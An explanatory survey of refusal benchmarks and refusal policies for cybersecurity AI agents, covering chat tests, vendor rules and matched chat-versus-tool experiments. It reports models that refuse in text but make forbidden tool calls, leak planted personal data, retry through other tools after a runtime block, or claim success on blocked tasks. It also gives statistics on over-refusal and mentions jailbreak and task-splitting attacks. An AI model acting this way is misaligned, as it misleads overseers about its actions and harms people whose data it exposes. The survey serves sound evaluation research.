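# Measuring how AI agents refuse harmful cybersecurity tasks

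## What a refusal test measures, and what changes when a model can act

Developers train large language models to decline some requests, such as those for help breaking into a computer or writing malicious software. A refusal benchmark measures how reliably a model does this. Researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and calculate the refusal rate, which is the share of replies that decline. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) count at least thirteen public collections of such requests for malicious code alone, the oldest from mid-2023.

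These tests began with chatbots, whose only output is text. Many language models now run as agents, which pursue a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. A cybersecurity agent can scan a network, read files and change settings on a live machine, so most of the harm it could do would come from its actions rather than its text. Its refusal rate on a list of prompts is still somewhat informative, but how informative depends on details of the test that the rate alone doesn't show.

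### One prompt, one reply

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), a project at Meta, is a good early example of a refusal test for cyberattacks. Offensive-security engineers wrote sentence fragments by hand, each naming a context or an attack technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The team combined the fragments into full requests and used a language model to vary the wording, which gave 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories of attack. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, then assessed whether each reply from the model under test would help someone carry out the attack. Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families complied with 53% of the requests on average, and the models that were better at coding complied more.

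When the judge marked a reply as helpful to an attacker, it was right 94% of the time, but it caught only 84% of the helpful replies. If those error rates held across all seven models, the true compliance rate would be closer to 59% than 53%.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, put the same design on a more formal footing. Their benchmark holds 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, one of them cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion, and they built it for red-teaming: authorised attempts to make a system fail, so that people can measure its weaknesses. Take a behaviour y, N test prompts x₁ to x_N meant to bring it out, a model f, and a classifier c that returns 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is then

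(1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

that is, the fraction of prompts that worked. They ran 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models and defences and found that no attack and no defence worked across the board. They also found that a dull technical choice, how many tokens of the reply the evaluator lets the model produce, could move the success rate by up to 30% under the text-matching metrics of earlier papers. Those papers had not fixed the number, so nobody could compare their results.

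A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any of these lists. Benchmarks therefore also need harmless prompts to detect over-refusal, which is declining a request the model should have helped with. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, plus 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by as small an edit as possible. For example, a question about killing (stopping) a Python process becomes a question about killing a person. Human annotators labelled each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Llama 2, with the standing instructions its developer first recommended, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. An unmoderated Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with even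 the most unsafe ones.

Röttger and colleagues attributed the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models reacted more to particular words than to the request as a whole. This is a problem in security work, where defenders routinely discuss attacks, exploits and payloads. XSTest no longer distinguishes very well between current models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which shows results for 81 models, lists the benchmark as saturated.

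Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to security in *CyberSecEval 2*. They defined a false refusal rate, the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses because it misclassifies them as dangerous, and wrote a set of "borderline" prompts to measure it. Their example of an ambiguous request is port scanning, probing a machine to see which network services it offers, which administrators and intruders both do routinely. Many of the models they tested could answer the borderline requests while still rejecting most requests for help with an attack.

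Current tests follow the same basic design with more components. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, which its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes as a composite of five evaluations. Four adapt public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, the last of which targets over-refusal. The firm wrote the fifth itself to test whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Grading has also become finer, as FORTRESS shows. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, had experts write 500 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, each with its own list of four to seven yes-or-no grading questions. Scale AI, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, pairs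 each adversarial prompt with a benign one and uses a panel of LLM judges to grade the responses.

None of the five is an agentic test, as far as the launch article describes them. Both quantities in the score are shares of requests that a model refused or answered. The risk taxonomy Artificial Analysis published with the index lists malicious tool calls as "future scope". The firm also limits this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the labels less ambiguous but excludes a large part of security work.

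### What the rate counts

A refusal rate can count unhelpful replies as refusals even when the model agreed to help. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 50 models on 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and graded replies by their content rather than their tone. A reply that opens with an apology and then gives substantial help counts as fulfilment, while one that opens with cheerful agreement but contains nothing useful counts as refusal. This rule is sensible for someone worried about harm, but it does not distinguish models that decline to help from models that lack the ability.

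The first CyberSecEval has the same property, because it judged replies by whether they were useful to an attacker. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged that a model asked for complex, novel malware might fail simply because its training had not given it the ability to write any. A weak model can therefore look well behaved on this kind of test, and a later, stronger version can look worse even with the same refusal training.

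Refusal is easier to confuse with inability when the model is an agent. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on web security tasks and found that two did badly because they lacked general skill as agents. They produced malformed instructions to their tools or stopped too early. Anyone who scored an unfinished task as a safe outcome would have mistaken this lack of skill for restraint. Evaluators usually address this by measuring ability separately, sometimes on a helpful-only model, a version that the developer trains without refusals for this purpose. Measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the best alternative, requires another kind of experiment.

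A refusal can also come from outside the model. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, which change the model itself, from system-level defences, which add something around it. Trained refusal, in which the model declines because of its own training, is a model-level defence. A safeguard classifier is a system-level defence, a separate detector that monitors traffic or model activity and can block a request or a reply. The two can look much alike to a user, who gets no help either way. But a developer can tighten, loosen or remove a classifier without changing the model, and someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them gets the trained refusals but not the classifier.

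For its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, so any filter the developer runs there can contribute to the score. It tests open-weight models on local machines with no safety classifier. The firm's reason is that a motivated person would reach each model this way, which makes the setup reasonable for measuring exposure. However, a gap in scores between a closed model and an open one can reflect these filters as well as differences in how the developers trained the models.

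Refusal rates from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. The thirteen collections that Young and Moody reviewed run from 100 prompts to 12,662, and some mix requests for an explanation with requests for working code, which are different tests. In an unpublished companion study by the same two authors, thirteen coding models refused almost every request for an explanation but refused the matching requests for code less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. None of the thirteen collections reports a statistic like Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far several raters agree beyond chance, for its refusal labels. XSTest, which is outside their review, does, with values between 0.89 and 0.97. Young and Moody decline to pool the refusal rates because, they argue, nobody could interpret the result.

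In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that three factors accounted for most of the differences between models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness sounds like a general readiness to refuse. If so, much of the difference between models on refusal tests may reflect how readily each one refuses rather than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

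### From a reply to a run

Suppose an administrator asks an agent to check the company's web server for missing security updates. The language model cannot access the server directly, so it works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model first produces a tool call, a structured instruction for software to carry out. In this example, the call runs a command that lists the programs on the server. The scaffold executes the command and returns the output. The model reads the version numbers, makes another call to look up the current releases, finds that two programs are out of date, checks whether the server uses them, and writes a short report. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is the trajectory. The agent's scope is the set of systems it may access and actions it may take, as authorised by someone. Here, it may inspect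 one server but not install anything.

Even a routine job like this could take a dozen tool calls or more, and the agent could decline, or stop and ask, at any one of them. A single-prompt test measures only the response to the first message.

CyberSecEval 2 moved slightly closer to testing agents by adding prompts that ask a model to misuse an attached code interpreter, a tool that runs the code the model writes. The models complied with between 13% and 47% of these prompts. Each test was still a single request, and an LLM judge decided whether the model had complied.

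*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why agent safety differs in kind from chatbot safety. A filter can block a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as deleting a file. Harm can also build up over a sequence of calls, and because each action changes what the agent reads next, an early mistake affects later decisions. The paper catalogues 40 benchmarks that test agents' behaviour, including AgentHarm, which sets harmful multi-step tasks. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks, they found no evidence that the four ranked the models similarly. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some disagreement is to be expected because the benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, but the result is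 still a reason not to treat any single agent score as a measure of a model's overall safety.

### The same work for both sides

Most of what a security agent does is dual-use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. In the first CyberSecEval, Bhatt and colleagues gave the example of a script that encrypts a person's home directory. Such a script protects that person's files, but it is also a component of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay. Because the researchers could not tell from the code alone whether a request was malicious, they tested only requests that were openly so.

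That choice made the labels easy to assign but left out the hard cases, as Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) complain in *CyberDualEval*. They split work on a software flaw into explaining it, demonstrating that someone can trigger it (a "proof of concept"), and building an exploit that achieves something for an attacker. They count explanation as safe and exploits as something to refuse. The middle stage depends on the flaw, because some demonstrations merely crash a program while others are already most of an attack. So three security specialists scored each demonstration on a four-level scale of how little work it would leave an attacker to do. Any two of them gave the same score in only 52.5% of comparisons, though they agreed on whether the demonstration was safe or risky in 82.4%. A benchmark that marks a model wrong for refusing a borderline task therefore relies on a label that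 specialists sometimes dispute.

Knowing exactly what a piece of work could do would still not settle whether to do it, because the difference between a security test and a crime is often whether the system's owner has given permission. Jones and colleagues write that "AI agents cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization." The permission usually sits in a contract or in somebody's job, but the agent has only what reaches it through the conversation and its tools, and an impostor can type the same sentence as an employee. If the model refuses all work on live systems, security professionals cannot use it, and if it accepts every claim of permission, there is no protection against people who lie.

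### Where the score and the risk part

A model can refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway. Chat benchmarks already account for replies that begin with a refusal and then supply the help, and Mazeika and colleagues check candidate classifiers against such replies. When a model has tools, the help need not appear in the reply. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that a February 2026 paper, *Mind the GAP*, observed cases across six leading models in which the model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through tool calls. A judge that reads only the text would record those runs as refusals.

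Steps that are each acceptable can also combine to cause harm. A user may exploit this through decomposition, which means splitting a harmful goal into parts that look innocent one at a time. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a model might inadvertently comply with a request in that form. The problem matters more with agents because they break tasks into small steps anyway. Reading version numbers, looking up known flaws in those versions and checking whether the affected program is in use are ordinary maintenance on a company's own server, but preparation for an intrusion on a stranger's. A judge that graded each call without the rest of the trajectory could pass them all.

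Sometimes the decisive fact turns up only partway through a task. The administrator's agent might discover at its ninth call that the server belongs to a supplier, or to a hospital that never gave permission. The agent should stop then, even though the opening request gave no reason to decline. An alarming request can also turn out to concern a practice machine with nothing of value on it, in which case an immediate refusal only wastes the user's afternoon. Jones and colleagues argue that trained refusals mostly respond to the surface of a request, and that an agent should first find out what its target is. In their realistic test settings, they therefore score whether an agent gathered information about the target before deciding, separately from whether it refused.

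## Proposed rules for what a cybersecurity agent should refuse

An evaluator has to decide what an agent should have done before marking its refusal right or wrong. Everyone agrees that an agent should refuse a request for ransomware, but there is no agreed answer for much ordinary security work, and people have only recently begun to write rules down. When Linder, Segal and colleagues published *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* in February 2026, they knew of no earlier cybersecurity framework built for refusal decisions. Four months later, Jones and colleagues presented their own framework as the first to set refusal boundaries for offensive security. Developers also have rules, which have more effect because they determine what users can get.

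Depending on the proposal, an agent should decide whether to refuse based on the technical content of the request, the system it targets, the type of activity, or the contents of the reply. The same decision can therefore be correct under one set of rules and wrong under another.

### Rating the content of a request

Linder and colleagues, at the AI security company Irregular, compared two versions of a request that amounted to credential theft. Both asked for the same actions, but one opened by stating a malicious purpose. Three frontier models refused that version and complied with the other. The researchers argue that a refusal policy should depend on what the requested work would do, and they propose five scales for rating that work.

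| Dimension | What the experts rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of the work of an attack the model would do if it complied in full | None, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full |
| Offensive Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm, assuming the user means harm | Negligible to catastrophic, in five levels |
| Technical Complexity | The security expertise that the reply or action would show | Non-expert to expert with ten or more years' experience |
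| Defensive Benefit | How far the work could improve the user's or their organisation's defences | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users would send this request or one very like it | Extremely rare to extremely common |

The scales are based on a comparison between how much a reply would help an attacker and how much it would help defenders. A reply helps an attacker by making an attack more likely to succeed, which matters more when the attack would do more harm. Contribution and complexity together are a proxy for this change in likelihood, because help with a difficult task matters most to someone who could not have done it alone. Benefit and frequency together are a proxy for the value to defenders. Complexity also affects that value, since expert help lets less skilled defenders do work they could not do before.

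Linder and colleagues assess harm one reply at a time but add up benefit over everyone who might ask. They argue that this is justified because a small fraction of attacks causes most of the damage.

The experts arrived at these five dimensions by looking for flaws in earlier versions. They wrote benign, dual-use and malicious prompts and rated each on a set of candidate scales, ignoring any purpose the prompt stated. Then they looked for counterexamples, meaning pairs of prompts with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. When they found one, they revised the definitions or added a scale. They also dropped scales that failed to separate such pairs. They stopped when they could find no obvious counterexample.

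One pair of requests in the paper is about making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Three existing catalogues of attack stages, including ATT&CK, classify the two requests identically, but the experts rated the network-device request as riskier, much more demanding, and less common among legitimate users.

This procedure exposes missing distinctions well, but only those the participants thought of. Linder and colleagues call the result a "structured synthesis of expert judgment" and do not claim that it is an objective measurement. They saw only minor disagreement over contribution. Frequency was far more subjective because each expert's sense of what is normal came from the places where they had worked, and the researchers recommend basing frequency on collected data instead.

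The contribution scale rates a request by how much work the attacker would still have to do, rather than by how many steps are left. For example, a user might ask an agent to scan a private Python codebase for syntax errors and unused imports, which contributes nothing to an attack. If the user asks for a scan of the same code for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious flaws in web applications, the contribution is minimal, because an attacker would learn where the weaknesses are but would still have to work out how to use them. If the user also wants an exploit for whatever the scan finds, the contribution becomes meaningful, because the model would be doing the main technical work. The request reaches the top level if the user also asks the agent to find vulnerable systems on the internet and run the exploit against them.

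Linder and colleagues sketch three possible policies for where in this sequence a model should start refusing, and deliberately recommend none of them. The strictest allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under this policy, a model would refuse to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest safer ones, even though this contributes nothing to an attack, because the experts rated the risk as medium. The researchers call the policy "certain to be overly restrictive". Another case is a request that legitimate users rarely make, with meaningful contribution to an attack, medium risk, modest complexity and significant defensive benefit. One policy allows it and the other two refuse it.

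So the framework can't determine which responses are correct until someone chooses a policy. Two evaluators could agree on every rating and still score the same model differently if they chose different policies, though they could find out why.

The ratings ignore stated intent because users can hide their intent and nobody can reliably infer it from the request alone. How often defenders make a request is a weak substitute, since a request they almost never make is somewhat more likely to come from an attacker but could also be a rare maintenance job. The case for ignoring stated intent is strong when a user claims a good purpose, but weaker when a user admits a bad one. Hardly any defender would write that they plan to break into somebody else's system, so refusing users who do would block almost no legitimate users, even if it stopped only careless attackers.

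Linder and colleagues describe their prompt-by-prompt approach as "necessary but not sufficient". They rate the model's contribution as if it did everything the user asked, so a long job set in a single request is rated as a whole. A user can get around this by splitting the job into smaller requests that each get a low rating, and they cite the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as an example. Tracing all the requests to one person would not help if the system still judged each in isolation. They want developers to add controls that assess a user's requests together.

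The scales can give the same rating to a request for advice and a request for an agent to carry out the same action. Linder and colleagues leave this distinction for later work. A rating of the request also cannot reflect anything the agent discovers after it starts.

### Looking at the target first

Jones and colleagues, at the AI security company Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University, propose that an agent examine the target before deciding whether to refuse. For instance, it could read a site's pages and check the certificate that identifies the site. The agent would then work out what kind of system it is dealing with and decide based on this evidence and the user's stated purpose.

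An agent can't reliably tell from the address in a request whether the target is a real system or a practice one, because a tester may give a practice machine the name of a well-known website. Mistaking a real system for a practice one is more dangerous than the reverse.

Once the agent knows what the target is, the proposed rule depends on which of three classes it belongs to:

- Red targets are critical infrastructure, where unauthorised testing could cause catastrophic harm. The agent should always refuse. Jones and colleagues name four domains: government, healthcare, the power grid and transportation systems.
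- Green targets are clearly fake, such as servers built for hacking competitions or dummy sites on the user's own machine. The agent should always help.
- Yellow covers everything else, and the right answer depends on context.

They chose the red domains because an attack there could cause immediate physical harm or disrupt society on a large scale, and they offer the list as a starting point. It omits banks and telephone networks, yet "government", read literally, includes a town council's events page. The rule also ignores permission because they think an agent cannot verify it. A hospital's own security team would therefore get the same refusal as a criminal.

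The obvious objection is that most real work falls in the yellow class, as Jones and colleagues concede. They say this is intentional and that policymakers, security professionals and AI developers should refine the boundaries together. The concession is still a large one, because inspection helps least in this class. Inspecting a retailer's server can show that it is real and belongs to the retailer, but not whether the retailer agreed to the test.

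An evaluator can therefore use the three classes to grade decisions about hospitals and toy servers, but the classes give no correct answer for the jobs in between. Jones and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem by tying every challenge to a red domain.

### What Anthropic blocks

A developer can't postpone deciding how to treat the middle class of requests, because its product has to handle every request. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported the return of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-use model, on 1 July. After redeploying the model, Anthropic published a detailed list of what it does and does not want to block. The list governs safeguard classifiers rather than trained refusal. Its four categories range from activities that mainly help attackers to those that mainly help defenders.

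Prohibited use includes ransomware, other malware, denial-of-service attacks, sabotage of power or water systems, and techniques for evading security software. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of these things, including evasion, but blocks them because the potential harm is high and real attackers use them often. This definition is broader than the one on an Anthropic help page for its Opus and Sonnet models, which limited prohibited activities to those with "little to no legitimate defensive application".

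High-risk dual use covers much of what professional testers do, including penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), developing exploits, and moving from one compromised machine to the next. It also includes security assessments of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems. Here too, whether an agent should refuse depends on authorisation, so Anthropic blocks these activities for general users and makes exceptions only for customers it has vetted.

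Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Benign use includes secure coding, patching known flaws, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

The list is hard to use as an answer key for low-risk requests. Anthropic expects to allow many of them but still blocks a large fraction as a "safety margin" that reduces the number of high-risk requests that get through. The margin also blocks some benign work. These blocks are deliberate, even though Anthropic would prefer to allow much of what the margin blocks. The margin could also interfere with target-aware refusal, since an agent behind such a filter might be unable to probe a server closely enough to learn what it is.

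Anthropic may therefore block a task without thinking that users shouldn't do it. Its *Usage Policy* likewise states that being blocked does not by itself mean a user has broken the rules. Anthropic later warned general users on a help page that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, although the July list counts reverse-engineering malware as benign.

The amount of blocking can also change a lot between versions. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic described its safeguards as equal in strength to the previous model's. An evaluator who had used the older filter's behaviour as the standard would have marked many of the newly allowed requests as failures.

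Anthropic has also changed its policy, most clearly on searching for software flaws. Under the July list, it aimed to block "high-uplift" searches, meaning searches for flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. This criterion makes sense as a description of risk, but it is hard to use for labeling requests because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is before finding it, and the label would change whenever a competitor released a better model.

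Later the same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduced a simpler rule. All users may have the model search source code, the text that programmers write, but the safeguards still block searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that companies distribute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 applied the same rule to that model in September. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code tend to be defenders, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program. It acknowledges that the rule also blocks some people who have innocent reasons to search a compiled program.

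This rule is much easier to apply, because an agent can usually tell from the material the user supplies whether the rule allows the request. But it is a rough proxy for the user's purpose. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else, and a company that wants to check a product it has bought will often have only the compiled version.

### Answering part of the request

The rules so far mostly treat the decision as a choice between helping and refusing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) sets out an alternative. Developers had traditionally trained models either to help as much as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether the safety policy allowed the prompt. OpenAI considered this brittle when users obscured their intent, and "especially ill-suited" to dual-use fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer can be safe but a sufficiently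 detailed one gives real help to an attacker.

OpenAI therefore trained the GPT-5 models to give what it calls safe completions. The training focuses on whether the reply is safe rather than whether the user's intent is good or bad, and it rewards the model for being as helpful as the policy permits. In the code-scanning example, the model might explain the flaw and supply a fix but leave out a working exploit. OpenAI compared the GPT-5 reasoning model with o3, an earlier model with conventional refusal training, and also ran controlled experiments. It reported that safety improved, especially on dual-use prompts, that the remaining failures were less severe, and that replies were substantially more helpful.

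OpenAI's safe completions and the Irregular framework from Linder and colleagues are both based on how useful the help would be to an attacker rather than on the user's purpose. But Linder and colleagues rate each request as though the model will fully comply, while OpenAI lets the model choose how much of the request to satisfy. Linder and colleagues mention partial replies as a possible extension of their framework.

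It is less clear how well the idea carries over to agents. A model can describe an attack in outline, but when it runs a command, the result often can't be limited to an outline. An agent could still do part of a job, such as finding a flaw and writing the patch but declining to build the exploit. This works best when the harmful part comes at the end.

A refusal rate also can't represent partial help. OpenAI's own tests of disallowed content use a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks only that the reply contains nothing unsafe under OpenAI's policy, so an outright refusal and a careful partial answer both pass. A benchmark with only two labels, refused and complied, has to give the partial answer one of them. Xie and colleagues count a reply with substantial help as fulfilling the request in SORRY-Bench, so a reply that passes OpenAI's test could count there as a failure to refuse.

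### The same request under different rules

The table below applies three of the standards to variations on the job of finding weaknesses in software. Linder and colleagues rated the two source-code requests. The other entries apply the published definitions.

| Request | Linder and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | Anthropic, general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a company's source code for common flaws | Minimal contribution | Yellow: depends on context | Allow |
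| Search a compiled program for the same flaws | Minimal contribution, probably higher complexity | Yellow: depends on context | Block |
| Search the source code and write an exploit | Meaningful contribution | Yellow: depends on context | Block |
| Exploit a flaw on a practice server | Meaningful contribution | Green: help | Block |
| Test a power grid's controls with the operator's permission | High risk, possibly high benefit | Red: refuse | Block |

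The proposals differ most on the practice server. Jones and colleagues would have the agent help, because there is nothing real to damage. Anthropic categorizes requests by activity and lists exploitation as high-risk whatever the target. Its testing suggests that its classifiers work this way too. Anthropic reports that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 fired consistently across all its tests of cyber capability, which use vulnerable software set up for the purpose. An evaluator using the red, yellow and green classes would therefore record over-refusal on runs that Anthropic would count as correct blocks.

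Both standards refuse an anonymous user's requests involving the power grid, but they disagree about the operator's own testers. Jones and colleagues would refuse the testers too, while Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a tier in which vetted teams may carry out authorised tests on power grids and flight systems. The disagreement is about whether the agent or the company running it must check permission. The company can examine documents beforehand, but vetting a team still doesn't establish whether it has permission to test the target it gives the agent.

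A user's stated intent can also change whether an agent should refuse. If a user asks for the ordinary source-code scan and mentions that they intend to use the results to break in, the request keeps the same ratings on the Irregular scales. Jones and colleagues would weigh the admission alongside what the agent finds out about the target. Anthropic bars any request with stated malicious intent, even from vetted users, so a model that ran the scan would be wrong under that rule, although it would run the same scan for a user who didn't state that intent.

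## Experiments that pose the same request with and without tools

Some requests are harmful under any of these rules, and researchers can use them to test the narrower question of whether a model that refuses in chat also refuses when it has tools. The direct way to test this is a matched design, in which a researcher poses a harmful request as ordinary chat and then again with tools available, including one that could carry it out. Everything else should stay as similar as possible. If the model declines in chat but makes the harmful call when it has the tools, its refusal did not carry over to tool use.

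The chat reply needs a judge, but a program can grade the tool run. A tool call consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments, so the program can check it against a fixed rule, such as that no call may request protected health data or leave an approval field blank. This check gives the same result every time, but it misses whatever the rule's author did not anticipate, including harm from a combination of permitted calls.

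### Words and actions in one run

A similar design gives the model tools from the start and compares its text with its tool calls in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time this way in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. The models played assistants in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each domain had four or five mock tools, which returned invented records containing marked personal details, and seven harmful scenarios, most of which used known jailbreak techniques. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. One version was neutral, one added safety reminders, and one urged the model to use its tools freely. Including repetitions and harmless control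 tasks, the experiment produced 17,420 usable runs.

The benchmark counts a run as safe in text if the final reply contains a refusal and none of the planted personal details. Its two main measures combine the text with the calls:

- GAP: the run is safe in text, but the model attempted at least one forbidden call.
- LEAK: the model attempted at least one forbidden call, and planted personal details appear in its reply.

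A run cannot be both. A GAP rate of zero is not necessarily good, because a model that never refuses in text also scores zero.

Every model produced GAP cases. Even with the safety reminders, about 5% of runs (219 of roughly 4,500) were GAP cases, and in 167 of them the model made exactly one forbidden call. GPT-5.2 had the widest split between its replies and its tool calls. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of its safe-looking replies (211 of 266) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

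The benchmark judges refusal from the final reply, after the tool calls have finished, so a model that fetched the records and then declined to pass them on counts as a GAP case. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that they can't always distinguish this from a model that refuses and acts anyway, but they argue that the call is already a violation because a real system would have run the query. That argument is convincing for a command that deletes or changes something, but the harm is probably smaller for a read whose result never reaches the user.

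GAP cases are also a minority of the failures. Averaged over the six models, about 36% of the runs with safety reminders included a forbidden call. In only about one in seven of the runs with a forbidden call, the model ended by refusing and did not reveal the data.

The system prompt strongly affected how often models avoided forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 73% of runs with the safety reminders but only 16% when the prompt encouraged tool use. Claude varied least, from 74% to 95%. Under the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, against 21% to 33% for the other models, and made no tool call in 74% of its runs. Cartagena and Teixeira treat this low tool use as partly a confound. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. But making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request, so excluding those runs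 discards many of Claude's successes.

They also tested runtime rules, software that checks each call as the model makes it. In one setting the rules only logged violations, and in another they blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from what the tools returned. Under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the LEAK rate for every model, from a drop of 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM-4.7. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points.

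Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that runtime rules catch harmful actions but don't deter models from attempting them. However, this experiment could hardly have detected deterrence, because the models learned of the blocking only when it stopped a call, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. It would be more useful to know what models do after a denial. In Cartagena and Teixeira's preliminary observations, some models stop, some retry through other tools, and a few report success on the blocked tasks.

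Later studies report different rates at which models refuse or object in text while still calling a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven small open-weight models a web-fetching tool and found that 33.6% of their calls for harmful requests came with a written refusal. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on plainly unethical workplace requests in five languages and found a refusal or objection alongside 8.57% of substantive tool calls. That figure depends on an LLM judge, and correcting it with a small hand-labelled sample raised the estimate to 13%, with an interval from 5% to 24%.

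Three of the 30 models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, made no substantive tool calls on the harmful requests. Gemini completed all 110 harmless control tasks, so it was not simply avoiding tools. The split therefore isn't inevitable, though Lumen-bench was an easier test than GAP because its requests used mild social pressure at most.

### The same request, asked twice

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) used the full matched design. (All of GAP's runs had tools, although Gupta, Saha and colleagues describe GAP as using this design too.) The 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and are arranged in triples: a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Half of the triples are harmful and half benign, so there are 384 harmful triples for each model.

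Each domain has five tools and one rule per tool, for 20 forbidden actions in total. The rules flag actions such as a request for protected data, the use of a missing or fake authorisation, or the sending of personal information to an unapproved recipient. They flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of benign tool runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the chat replies were refusals.

If a model makes many unsafe calls, the cause could be that it rarely refuses anything or that its refusals fail to carry over. To isolate failures to carry over, Gupta and colleagues define conditioned divergence. Let R be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat. Then

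conditioned divergence = (requests in R that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (requests in R).

For example, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests (75.3%) in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 51.9%.

The table gives the results without added pressure. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each model made an unsafe call on the requests it had *not* refused in chat.

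| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | about 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | about 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | about 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | about 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | about 14% |

Chat refusals can be informative even when divergence is high, as the last two columns show. Every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat. The rate was about half as high for Llama and Gemma, but only ten points lower for Qwen.

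Chat refusal rates poorly predicted which models were safest with tools. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, yet Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Command R did best mainly because it seldom used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On benign requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

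Models can give harmful answers without using the tool. In the web-page study, Nawal and colleagues also graded replies that models gave without fetching anything. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, mostly from what it had learned in training. A rule that checks only tool calls would have missed most of these answers.

Added pressure raised the divergence to 65.7% for Qwen and 34.7% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced divergence for every model relative to the neutral prompt. Gemma's fell from 25% to 3%, while Qwen's was still 39%.

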